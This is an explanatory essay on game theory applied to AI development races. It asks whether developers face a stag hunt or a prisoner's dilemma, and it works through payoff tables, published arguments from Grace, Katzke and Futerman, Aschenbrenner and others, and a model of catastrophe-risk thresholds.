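# Is restraint among AI developers a stag hunt?

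## What does it mean to call restraint in AI development a stag hunt?

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, compete to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). Several leaders of such companies have said publicly that the technology could end in catastrophe, even human extinction, yet their companies keep building it. The usual explanation is that they are in a race, so a developer that showed restraint, by pausing or working more slowly than it could for the sake of safety, would only hand the lead to somebody else.

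Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has two well-known models of a race that leaves everyone worse off. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other side does. In a stag hunt, each side would prefer to hold back if it could be confident that the other would too. The two can be hard to tell apart from the outside because both can end with everyone racing, but their remedies differ considerably. Some writers on AI argue that the AI race is a stag hunt and that most people have mistaken it for a prisoner's dilemma.

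### Rousseau's hunters and the four payoffs

The stag hunt story comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* (1755), which describes early humans hunting a deer together. Each hunter understood that he had to stay at his post, but if a hare passed within reach of one of them, he would have gone after it "without scruple", as quoted in *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001). The John Templeton Foundation quotes the end of the passage, in which the hunter catches the hare and cares very little that he has made his companions lose their prey.

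In Rousseau's story, a hunter leaves the deer hunt because there is a hare and he isn't thinking about anyone else, not because he is afraid. In the modern game, he has a reason to leave only if he doubts that his partner will stay. In Skyrms's version, a share of the deer is worth 4, a hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does, and waiting for the deer alone is worth 0, so a hunter who knew his partner would stay would stay too.

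In the AI version, "hold back" stands for hunting the deer and "race" for chasing the hare. The table shows what one of two developers gets in each of the four possible outcomes.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer holds back** | R | S |
| **Developer races** | T | P |

The letters come from the older literature on the prisoner's dilemma: R is the reward for cooperating, T the temptation payoff, P the punishment when both defect, and S the "sucker's payoff". The developer's temptation is T minus R, the gain, if any, from racing while the other holds back.

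Three definitions do most of the work from here on. A *best reply* is the option that pays a player most, given what the other player does. A *dominant strategy* is an option that is the best reply to everything the other player might do. A *Nash equilibrium*, after the mathematician John Nash, is a pair of choices in which each is a best reply to the other, so that neither player gains by switching alone. Skyrms gives numbers for both games:

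| Outcome for one player | Payoff | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | R | 4 | 3 |
| Races alone | T | 3 | 4 |
| Both race | P | 3 | 2 |
| Holds back alone | S | 0 | 1 |

Take the stag hunt column. If the rival holds back, holding back pays 4 and racing pays 3, so the best reply is to hold back. If the rival races, holding back pays 0 and racing pays 3, so the best reply is to race. Neither option is dominant. Joint restraint is a Nash equilibrium and so is the joint race, and whichever of them the players are in, nobody has a reason to leave it alone. (There is a third equilibrium on paper, in which both players choose at random with exactly the right odds, but the slightest change in one player's odds tips the other toward a definite choice.)

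In the prisoner's dilemma column, a player whose rival holds back gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If the rival races, the player gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is therefore the dominant strategy, and the only equilibrium is for both to race, although each would get 3 instead of 2 if both held back.

In general terms, a stag hunt is any game in which R > T, P > S and R > P, and a prisoner's dilemma is any game in which T > R > P > S. Three neighbouring games come up often enough to need names:

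- **Chicken:** each player wants to race if the other yields and to yield if the other races, because the joint race is the worst outcome of all (T > R > S > P).
- **Harmony:** restraint is the best reply whatever the other does (R > T and S > P).
- **Deadlock:** racing is dominant and both players actually prefer the joint race to joint restraint (T > P > R > S).

### Joint restraint is better than what?

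In both the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma, each player prefers joint restraint to a joint race (R > P). People usually mean this when they say that everybody would be better off if everybody slowed down, but because it is true of both games, it doesn't show which one is being played. The stag hunt differs from the prisoner's dilemma in that each player also prefers joint restraint to racing alone while the rival holds back (R > T).

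A chief executive who says "We would slow down if everyone else did" could mean either of two things. She may mean that she would sign a binding deal under which all companies slow down, because she prefers that to a race. Any player in a prisoner's dilemma would say the same. Or she may mean that if her rivals had already stopped, she would stop too without being forced to, which is true only of a player in a stag hunt.

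The opposing slogan, "if we don't build it, they will", has a similar gap. Anyone who uses it assumes that the rival races, and compares racing too (P) with holding back alone (S). Since P > S in both games, the slogan fits both.

Writers on AI policy have often needed only the weaker comparison. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then at OpenAI, worried that competition would push companies to spend too little on safety. They called this a collective action problem, meaning that cooperating is irrational for each company on its own, although each prefers joint cooperation to joint defection (R > P). They loosened an older definition, which required that each party gain by defecting *regardless* of what the others do, so that each need only gain by defecting *given what it expects* the others to do. The older definition describes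 a prisoner's dilemma, while theirs also covers a stag hunt among distrustful players. Someone who accepts that AI safety is a collective action problem therefore needs a further argument about T to conclude that it is a stag hunt.

### From savings to arms

Economists had distinguished the two games decades earlier. Sen (1967), in *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount*, studied how much a society should save and invest for the future. As Hammond (2008) reconstructs it in *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*, Sen compared two games with many players. In the "isolation paradox", a form of prisoner's dilemma, each person does better by defecting even when everyone else cooperates. In the "assurance problem", each person does better by cooperating, but only if all the others cooperate. The stag hunt's other name, the assurance game, comes from this second game.

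Sen's many-player version is demanding, and it is probably closer to the situation of half a dozen AI companies than the two-by-two table is. Skyrms remarks that a stag hunt is harder with a thousand hunters than with two, because when the hunt succeeds only if everyone cooperates, each hunter has to trust many more people.

The political scientist Robert Jervis applied the stag hunt to international politics in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), which opens with Rousseau's hunters and ranks their outcomes R > T > P > S. For states, he wrote, the best outcome is cooperation and disarmament (R), followed by being armed while others are disarmed (T), then an arms competition with a high risk of war (P), and last being disarmed while others are armed (S). States may fail to reach the best outcome even though they all prefer it.

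Jervis added the fear that was missing from Rousseau. He gave several reasons why a hunter might expect another to abandon the stag, even though both would rather catch it. The other man might misunderstand the situation, lose control of himself at the sight of a rabbit, or suspect that a third hunter is unreliable. Saying any of this aloud makes matters worse, because it gives the others more reason to expect the speaker to defect, and so to defect themselves.

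Jervis thought that states face problems the hunters do not. Governments cannot bind their successors, so a state that is content today may be ambitious in ten years. Many of the things a state does to make itself safer also make others less safe, which is the security dilemma of his title. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy threatened any country with a coast. He distinguished the stag hunt, in which hunters have only defensive incentives to defect, from the prisoner's dilemma, in which players have "offensive as well as defensive incentives to defect".

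One of Jervis's footnotes is relevant to AI. It discusses a 1903 British army memorandum on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. The memorandum considered what would follow if Britain alone built, if Russia alone built and if both did, and concluded that Britain should build. Jervis points out that it never mentioned the possibility that neither side would. Without that outcome, the payoff table has no R, so nobody can ask whether R is greater than T.

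### The argument about AI

With the games in place, the argument that AI developers are in a stag hunt takes four steps.

1. A catastrophe caused by advanced AI would fall on every developer, including the one that built the system.
2. Developers think such a catastrophe likely if anyone builds advanced AI by racing.
3. Each developer therefore prefers joint restraint even to racing alone (R > T).
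4. So each developer races only because it fears that the others will not hold back.

On this view, the first premise separates AI from an ordinary contest for a market or a weapon. A country that arms while its neighbour disarms gains an advantage, and the harm falls on the neighbour. But a developer that wins the AI race with a system it cannot control gains nothing, because it dies or loses power along with everybody else. Joint restraint avoids that risk, but it requires developers to give up the prize they could seek by racing alone.

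Put that way, whether premise 3 follows from premise 2 depends on how likely the developer thinks catastrophe is, and on how much it values winning compared with how bad it considers the catastrophe. "Likely" doesn't specify a probability, and a developer could think catastrophe quite likely and still find the prize worth the risk.

The move from premise 3 to premise 4 relies on an unstated assumption, that P > S. A developer that holds back alone does not escape the catastrophe, since a rival's uncontrolled system would be as deadly to it as its own. It also gives up whatever chance it had of winning, or of building the winning system more carefully than the rival would. If holding back alone lowered the danger enough, S would rise above P and the game would be harmony, with no race to explain. The word "only" in premise 4 also depends on what the payoffs include. A company has investors,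 staff and debts as well as a chief executive who may fear extinction. R and T have to reflect the company's preferences with all of these counted, and a leader's private fear may be a poor guide to them.

The hunting story fits AI badly in one respect. Hunting hare is safe, since Skyrms's hare is worth 3 whatever the others do, but racing to develop AI is not safe in any ordinary sense. By premises 1 and 2, a developer that races risks a disaster that would also affect the developers who held back. Racing is cautious only compared with being the one developer that stopped. The name "stag hunt" still can apply, because it refers to the order of the four payoffs, and that order can hold even when racing is dangerous.

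### Assurance and enforcement

*Assurance* is information that makes a developer confident that others are holding back, without changing the developer's payoffs. An example is an inspector's report that a rival has halted a training run. *Enforcement* means penalties or force that change the payoffs so that racing is no longer worthwhile, such as fines, the loss of a licence or the seizure of computer chips.

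In a stag hunt, assurance can be enough. If each player is convinced that the other will hold back, each will hold back too, because 4 is better than 3. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same assurance doesn't help, because a player who is certain that the rival will hold back can race and get 4 instead of 3, so T has to come down. Using Skyrms's numbers, suppose a regulator imposes a fine worth 2 on any developer that races while the other holds back. T falls from 4 to 2, below R, which is 3, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt, in which the players still need assurance. If the regulator fines every developer that races, P also falls, from 2 to 0, and the game becomes harmony.

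The diagnosis therefore matters a great deal. Assurance takes effort, but companies could in principle arrange it among themselves. Enforcement generally takes a government, and between governments there may be nobody to do it. Askell and colleagues observe that any change in payoffs or expectations that would solve a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but not the reverse. The economist Carlisle Ford Runge reached a similar view by studying fisheries and other resources open to all. In *The Innovation of Rules and the Structure of Incentives* (1984), he accepted that some coercion is necessary where defection dominates. He argued that where there are two equilibria, spreading information and coordinating expectations may be enough, provided that a "critical mass" of users comes to expect restraint from the rest.

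Runge also thought that many real fisheries would settle in between, with most boats keeping to the limit and a few free riders profiting. A fishery can survive that, but if premises 1 and 2 are right, the world might not survive even one AI developer that races on while the others wait, so a critical mass that doesn't include every developer may be no use.

The same worry arises with only two developers. Suppose one has a stag hunter's preferences and the other is tempted, with T greater than R. The tempted developer races whatever the other does, and the stag hunter's best reply is to race as well, so the only equilibrium is for both to race. Accurate information would not help, because it would only confirm the stag hunter's fear. Nobody could truthfully reassure the stag hunter unless the tempted developer faced a penalty for racing larger than what it gains by racing while the other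 holds back.

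## On what grounds do proponents say the AI race is a stag hunt?

The dangers of a race show at most that mutual restraint is better than everyone racing (R > P), so the case for a stag hunt rests on showing that mutual restraint is also better than racing while others hold back (R > T). Proponents can argue that winning is worth less than it seems, or that mutual restraint is worth more. The main published arguments combine these two claims in different ways, and some don't fully compare R with T.

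### Five things that make cooperation easier

Askell and colleagues wanted to know what would help AI companies cooperate on safety, and they left open which game the companies are in. By cooperating they meant keeping up an acceptable level of investment in safety, so two companies could cooperate and still compete hard on everything else. Write q for the probability that the rival cooperates. A company then does better by cooperating if

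qR + (1 − q)S > qT + (1 − q)P.

They derive one factor that favours cooperation from each of the five quantities in the inequality. The factors are "high trust" (a higher q), "shared upside" (a higher R), "low exposure" (a higher S, so a developer loses less by cooperating with a rival that doesn't), "low advantage" (a lower T) and "shared downside" (a lower P).

The same inequality can be written as q(R − T) > (1 − q)(P − S). If T > R, the left side is negative, and as long as P > S, no value of q satisfies the inequality, which is why assurance fails in a prisoner's dilemma.

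Askell and colleagues treat T as something that customers, courts and regulators can lower. They ask why drug companies, which also gain from reaching the market early, don't race to the bottom on safety. They think the most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and market forces make those companies pay for more of the harm they cause. If so, drug companies show restraint largely because other people have shaped their payoffs to favor it.

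One of their footnotes describes a case closer to a stag hunt. A company that wins a race by cutting safety might think its own system worse than no system, but release it anyway because it expects a rival's to be worse still. But this company built its system in a hurry. If its rival had stopped, it would have had time to build a safer one and might then have been glad to win. Proponents who argue from the dangers of a race therefore have to say how many of those dangers remain for a developer whose rivals have stopped.

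### If the winner may be the AI

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, does compare R with T. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace 2022) describes three games. In the arms race, building weapons costs 1, and a player with more weapons than the other takes everything the other owns, which is worth 10. In the "suicide race", everyone loses everything if anyone builds. In the "safety-or-suicide race", if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that everyone loses everything, and otherwise the arms race payoffs apply.

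| Grace's game | R | T | P | S | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race | 0 | 9 | −1 | −10 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Safety-or-suicide race | 0 | −1 | −6 | −10 | Stag hunt |
| Suicide race | 0 | −11 | −11 | −10 | Harmony |

In the safety-or-suicide race, a player who builds alone gives up 1 and has an even chance of gaining or losing 10, for an expected payoff of −1. If both players hold back, each gets 0. The payoff for mutual restraint (R) is therefore greater than the payoff for building alone (T), and each player wants to do whatever the other does.

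Grace's result depends on the 50% chance of doom. With her other numbers unchanged, a chance below 45% turns the game back into a prisoner's dilemma, and one above 90% turns it into harmony. She says she made the numbers up, and she concludes only that it is far from obvious that AI developers are in or near an arms race, and that people should stop assuming that they are.

Grace argued in *Time* in 2023 that in a classic arms race one side could always get ahead and win, but "with AI, the winner may be advanced AI itself". *The Selfish Moratorium* makes a similar point, that a developer which loses control of its system may have created "a new, superior rival". Grace compares the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get across by stepping carefully, but one person thinks that he can sprint more carefully than Bob, and that Bob might sprint. If Bob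 stood still, that person would no longer have to worry about him, but would still sprint if he were confident enough in his own footwork.

Grace doesn't think the game must be a stag hunt. She also built a spreadsheet model in which two players each divide their effort between safety and capabilities, and part of each player's safety work helps the other. In one example, misaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, the rival puts everything into capabilities, and half of any safety work carries over to the rival. The other player's best move is still to work only on safety. That gives up any chance of finishing first, but making the rival's system half as safe as it could be is worth more. The player should therefore hold back even against a racer, and doesn't need assurance that the rival will do the same. Grace acknowledges that the result depends heavily on how much of the safety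 work the rival uses.

Grace's latest version of the argument, *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), distinguishes what people are doing from what would benefit them. It describes cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can, though nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. Their hurry doesn't show that hurrying is wise. This is a fair point against anyone who infers a prisoner's dilemma from the fact that companies race. But the analogy is hard to reconcile with the claim that developers race *only* because they fear one another. The citizens have misjudged the prize, and news that the next city had left its horse outside might encourage them to bring in their own.

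### Three barriers to winning

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman make the argument about states, using a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance on nearly all cognitive tasks. They adopt two assumptions from people who want the United States to race: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are informed, rational and concerned above all with survival. They don't defend either assumption, but argue that anyone who accepts both should conclude that racing is a mistake, because a state would have to get past three dangers to win.

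The first danger is war. A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would have reason to attack data centres and chip factories before the project was finished. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this: the rival doesn't understand what superintelligence means, the project stays secret, or the rival thinks it has a good chance of winning the race itself. A rival that has held back is unlikely to think so. A state that races alone may therefore be in more danger of attack than one in a close race, so the threat of war lowers T.

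The risk of losing control of an AI system lowers T less clearly. Katzke and Futerman think loss of control is more likely in a race for two reasons. First, an AI system could gain a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. Second, competition would push states to neglect that work. A state racing alone would still face the fast growth, but much less competitive pressure.

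The last danger is concentration of power. The few people in control of a superintelligence would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, and Katzke and Futerman think a coup would become far more likely. A government that cares about its constitution would see this as a drawback, but it may be part of the appeal for the people who expect to be in control.

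From these dangers they conclude that both states would prefer that nobody build superintelligence. The "crucial implication", they write, is that a state will refrain from building it if it believes the other will too. They call this a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt, and illustrate it with payoffs of R = 10, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0. But preferring joint restraint to a race doesn't imply anything about T, the payoff for building alone. They get a low T by assuming that states care only about survival. Such a state is already safe if nobody builds superintelligence, so it gains nothing by winning, and any real chance of disaster is enough to deter it.

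One of their own examples can be used to check this. Suppose the United States thinks there is a 10% chance that it would lose control of its own system. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't, which it considers as bad as extinction. It builds, because 10% is less than 20%. If it became certain that China would not build, it would compare 10% with zero and stop. Now suppose that it also wants economic growth, cures for disease or dominance over China. It might accept a 10% risk for those, or at least a 1% risk, and then T is greater than R. The argument therefore depends more on the premise about states' motives than on the three dangers.

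They also treat R > P as if it established R > T when they discuss how much trust states would need. They write that a state needs less confidence that the other will cooperate as the gap between the payoffs for joint restraint and a joint race grows. By the inequality above, the confidence needed depends on R − T and P − S. With their payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too. If T rises from 2 to 9.9, the state needs to be about 91% sure, although the gap between R and P hasn't changed.

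Katzke and Futerman expect a treaty to need little enforcement, since the prospect of war "may be enforcement enough". But the threat of an attack on data centres is itself a penalty for racing. To the extent that this threat makes racing alone worse for a state than mutual restraint, the states are in a stag hunt because each can punish the other.

### A smaller prize and a better truce

A more gradual argument starts from the prisoner's dilemma and changes one payoff at a time. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct the case for racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI agents at least as good as the most competent humans in every cognitive field. The case rests on four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon, it would let whoever controls it dominate everyone else, a nation's security depends on who controls it, and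 somebody else is racing or is likely to. They then revise the payoffs in three steps.

| Stage of the argument | R | T | P | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Add the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Doubt that a win would be decisive | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Add the gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The proponents ask readers to focus on the order of the payoffs rather than their exact values. Their longest argument, about the dangers of racing, covers takeover by misaligned AI, misuse, preventive war, nuclear instability and the slow loss of human control. It supports only a lower P, the payoff when both sides race. T, the payoff for racing alone, is still greater than R, the payoff when both hold back, so the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. Several of these dangers would also threaten a state that raced alone, so the proponents could have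 argued that T is lower too.

Proponents lower T, the payoff from racing while others hold back, only when they question how decisive a win would be. An AI system one step ahead of its rivals might not confer much power, and a state might need to be fifteen steps ahead. Such a lead would be hard to build, because catching up is often easier than pushing forward. It would also be hard to keep, because rivals could steal the technology. On a five-level scale of computer security, they report, people generally put AI companies at level two or three, while stopping theft by the best-resourced states requires level five. A rival that was falling behind could also turn to sabotage or missiles. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* adds that even a superintelligence might leave dozens of a rival's nuclear warheads ready to launch.

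All this lowers T to 3, the same as R. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is then no longer dominant, but this is true only of strict dominance. Racing still does as well as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races, so a state would be indifferent between the two only if it were completely certain that its rival would hold back.

The game becomes a stag hunt at the last step, when they raise R from 3 to 5. They justify the increase by what states could gain by cooperating, such as joint safety research, ways of preventing misuse, lower tension, and agreements that states verify and perhaps enforce. These gains may be real, but two states would need a working agreement to get most of them, and wouldn't get them if both merely happened to hold back. If that agreement includes sanctions for racing, part of the remedy is already in the payoffs that are supposed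 to show which remedy is needed.

Their doubts about a decisive win also can't simply be added to Katzke and Futerman's case. If AI gives no state an overwhelming advantage, a state has less to gain by racing alone, but a rival also has less reason to start a war over it, and an AI system that escaped control might be less able to overpower everyone. No one knows whether the gain from racing or the danger would shrink more.

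Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also dispute the fourth assumption. They argue that no state was yet seriously racing to AGI, citing low government investment and the free movement of talent between countries. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, also deny that the contest with China is a race. If that is right, a state that starts racing may provoke the other into racing too. This is a good reason not to treat q as fixed, since each side's conduct affects what the other expects, but it has no bearing on whether a state would rather win alone.

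### Why racing might still pay

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gives probably the best-known case for racing in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 work *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He thinks a lead of one to three years could then be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological advantage in the Gulf War, when the coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi ones. He thinks such a lead could also let a state find and disable its enemy's nuclear weapons. He calls hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful", because any government that took AI seriously enough to fear it would also see the advantage of breaking out of the treaty.

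He gives two reasons for a breakout, the incentive to race ahead and "the fear that others will act on this incentive". In a stag hunt, players have only the second reason to defect. If developers also have the first, T is greater than R, and assuring them that others will hold back won't remove the incentive.

Aschenbrenner's more serious challenge to the proponents is about safety. He agrees that a close race would be terribly dangerous, so he wants the United States to be far ahead. A country with a two-year lead could stop for six months at a critical moment to work on safety, but one with a two-month lead could not. On this view P is dreadful, as the proponents say, but T isn't, because a developer racing alone has time to be careful. Much of the evidence for a stag hunt is about the dangers of close races and doesn't bear on this claim.

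Katzke and Futerman reply that a comfortable lead would itself provoke an attack, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that thieves could wipe it out. Grace adds that winning is futile for the more careful side if it can't make its system safe enough to survive. Extra time helps only if the leader can tell when to stop and knows what to do with the pause. None of these authors settles the empirical question of how much a lead reduces the danger.

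Other arguments for racing are weaker than they look because they concern the wrong payoffs. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* holds that states will race even when catastrophe is likely, because they regard "guaranteed defeat" as worse. But defeat is guaranteed only if the rival races. Like the slogan "if we don't build it, they will", this argument is about P and S, so it fits a stag hunt as well as a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) points out that making defeat worse, by any amount, never turns a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma on its own.

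Dodge and Hochberg (2026) do address T, but only China's. They write that China wants an AI arms control agreement because it intends to cheat while the United States complies, and they compare this to Germany's conduct under the Treaty of Versailles. If they are right, China's T is greater than its R, and the game is not a stag hunt, which requires every player's R to exceed its T. But Germany's secret weapons threatened other countries, whereas a government that secretly built an AI system it might not be able to control would endanger itself. The precedent therefore applies best to a government that thinks this danger is small.

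Formal models don't settle the matter either, because their results depend on their assumptions. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, so it assumes that T > R. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND report, is less committed to the prisoner's dilemma than its title suggests. In its model, two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to managing risk. When the advantage of being first outweighs the perceived risks of acceleration, countries tend to accelerate. When the risks outweigh the advantage, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable, much as in a stag hunt. The model also assumes it is certain that exactly one country will develop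 AGI, so restraint can only mean going more slowly, and neither country can choose a world without AGI.

### From states to companies

The word "developer" can mean a company or a country, and some authors use a single model for both. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* mentions Anthropic and OpenAI alongside the United States and China. *Who's Driving?* (Young 2025) puts states and private laboratories in one set of players. Abraham and colleagues instead assume that countries guide what their firms do. None of this shows that companies and states have the same preferences.

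Katzke and Futerman's barriers change considerably when applied to companies instead of states. Google poses no military threat to OpenAI's data centres. A foreign government might attack them, but that threat wouldn't depend on whether Google had held back. The risk of losing control still applies, since an uncontrolled system would be no safer if a company owned it. Concentration of power may well have the opposite effect, because Katzke and Futerman list a single company among those who might end up controlling a superintelligence, and what they count as a loss for the country could be a gain for that company.

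Companies also bear a smaller share of the harm. Askell and colleagues note that an AI disaster could hurt many people who never bought the product, and that a company can't pay out more than it has. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion can race alone, with a 90% chance of gaining $2 trillion and a 10% chance of causing $100 trillion of damage. The expected damage to society is $10 trillion, far more than the company could gain. The shareholders can lose at most their $1 trillion, so their expected loss is $0.1 trillion against an expected gain of $1.8 trillion. The company would therefore rather race alone (T > R), even though joint restraint is better for society (R > T).

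Extinction is a special case because shareholders and executives would die too, and limited liability wouldn't protect them. Even so, a company that counts only its own losses will give extinction much less weight than a government that counts the losses of all its citizens. Askell and colleagues don't believe that companies care only about profit. They assume this mainly to examine a worst case. Leaders and staff may care a great deal about everyone else. Grace, by contrast, argues that most people have little reason to care whether Meta beats Microsoft, but researchers and investors who want fame and fortune may care very much.

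Companies are better placed than states to hold back in two respects. A company that holds back alone may lose customers, staff and investors, but it doesn't lose its sovereignty, so its fear of being left behind should be weaker. Companies also have governments above them that can enforce restraint, and states don't. But Askell and colleagues point out that national law has limits, because AI companies can generally move, and countries may compete to attract them with looser rules.

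## How likely must catastrophe be before a developer prefers joint restraint?

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, models the trade-off between the prize and the danger simply enough to solve by hand. A developer must fear catastrophe somewhat to prefer joint restraint to a joint race, and usually must fear it more to prefer joint restraint to racing alone.

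### Two thresholds

The model has two developers and four quantities. W is the value of winning safely, L (usually negative) is the value of losing to a rival's safe AI, D is the size of the loss in a catastrophe, and p is the chance that the winner loses control of its system. Only the winner's system matters, because the post assumes that the first superintelligence can defeat or prevent any later one. If both developers race, each has an even chance of finishing first. If neither races, each gets 0.

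Write m for the average of winning and losing, (W + L)/2. The four payoffs are then:

- R = 0
- T = (1 − p)W − pD
- P = (1 − p)m − pD
- S = (1 − p)L − pD

A developer prefers joint restraint to a joint race (R > P) when 0 > (1 − p)m − pD. The right side equals m − p(m + D), so the condition is

p > m/(m + D).

Call this the joint-race threshold. The developer prefers joint restraint to racing alone (R > T) when 0 > (1 − p)W − pD, and the same steps give

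p > W/(W + D).

This value of p is the temptation threshold, above which a developer gains nothing by racing while the other holds back. A stag hunt also requires P > S. The difference, P − S, is (1 − p)(W − L)/2, which is positive whenever winning is better than losing and catastrophe isn't certain. The game is therefore a stag hunt for every p above the temptation threshold and below 100%.

If W = 1, L = −0.5 and D = 9, a catastrophe is nine times as bad as a safe win is good, and m = 0.25. The joint-race threshold is then 0.25/9.25, or about 2.7%, and the temptation threshold is 1/10, or 10%.

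| Chance of catastrophe | R | T | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0.90 | 0.16 | −0.59 | Deadlock |
| 5% | 0 | 0.50 | −0.21 | −0.93 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 20% | 0 | −1.00 | −1.60 | −2.20 | Stag hunt |

A developer that puts the risk at 5% can sincerely say that everyone should stop, and would still race if everyone else did stop.

The temptation threshold depends only on the ratio of D to W. If the two are equal, it is 50%. If D is 99 times W, it is 1%. The post uses this to answer Hunter Ash, a critic of AI safety advocates, who wrote that the logic of deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". For temptation, that is true only if catastrophe is no worse than winning is good. The post calls a ratio of nine conservative, because catastrophe means permanently losing control of the future and probably extinction. The ratio is a value judgment, though,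 so technical evidence about p cannot settle it.

Ash worried mainly about losing to a rival that builds in secret. The value of losing, L, doesn't affect the temptation threshold, because a developer can't lose to a rival that has held back. L does affect how much trust a developer needs before it will hold back, as well as the joint-race threshold. If losing were worth 0.5, perhaps because the winner would share the benefits, the joint-race threshold would rise from 2.7% to 7.7%. If losing were as bad as winning is good (L = −1, the post's starting case), that threshold would fall to zero.

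More developers also make a joint race less attractive. With three equal developers and L = −0.5, each has a one in three chance of gaining 1 and a two in three chance of losing 0.5, for an average of zero even with no risk of catastrophe. But the temptation threshold stays at 10%, because a developer racing alone has no competitors, however many others hold back. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find a similar turning point in a richer model, where firms divide their resources between speed and safety. Above a critical number of firms, the firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

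Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that developers still race because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they stayed in the market, so they may as well try to win. In the LessWrong model, the harm from a catastrophe, D, lowers both P, the payoff when everyone races, and S, the payoff for holding back while others race, by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the difference between them. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, calls this the "cancellation effect" and concludes that a larger catastrophe doesn't deter a race. But Tan is describing a race already under way, in which each side assumes the other will accelerate. A larger D still lowers T, the payoff for racing while others hold back, so it can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt even though it gives no developer a reason to stop first.

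### Racing alone and racing together

The analysis above assumes the same p whether one developer races or two do. Abraham and colleagues also assume the same loss whether one country accelerates or both do, and they note that the game would change if two racers created more danger than one.

There are reasons to think developers would be more cautious if they had no rivals to outrun. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs during the period in which AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts. When the labs race, this takes 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Under a common rule that limits their research, it takes 69 months and the chance is 4.1%. If the labs no longer competed for a prize, but each still counted only its own share of the danger, the risk would fall below about 11%, closing more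 than 90% of the gap. This case is probably the model's closest equivalent to a developer with no rivals. Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the model shows only how much competition could matter. If the risk from racing is 25% instead, removing the competition closes only 69% of the gap.

Let p1 be the chance of catastrophe when one developer races alone and p2 the chance when both race. The payoffs T and S now depend on p1, because exactly one developer is racing in each case, and P depends on p2. The calculation below is our own and keeps W = 1, L = −0.5 and D = 9.

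| Risk alone (p1) | Risk together (p2) | R | T | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | 0 | 0.50 | −0.49 | −0.93 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 5% | 30% | 0 | 0.50 | −2.53 | −0.93 | Chicken |
| 12% | 15% | 0 | −0.20 | −1.14 | −1.52 | Stag hunt |
| 12% | 30% | 0 | −0.20 | −2.53 | −1.52 | Harmony |

The temptation threshold is still 10%, but it now applies only to p1. A developer that puts the risk of catastrophe at 30% in a race and 5% if it proceeds alone is playing chicken. It would give way to a determined rival but race if it learned that the rival had given way, so assurance that the rival will hold back would make matters worse. These numbers roughly represent Aschenbrenner's position on a comfortable lead, although he doesn't think the United States should give way to anyone.

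Raising p2 never turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. It makes joining a race less attractive, so P falls below S, and the game becomes chicken or harmony depending on p1. In general, P > S requires that

p2 < (m − L + p1(L + D))/(m + D).

If the chance of catastrophe when one developer races alone (p1) is 12%, the chance when both race can be at most about 19% for the game to be a stag hunt. So a stag hunt requires that racing alone be dangerous and that a second racer not add too much danger. Proponents who argue that competition raises the risk above that limit are in effect arguing that a developer should stop whatever its rival does.

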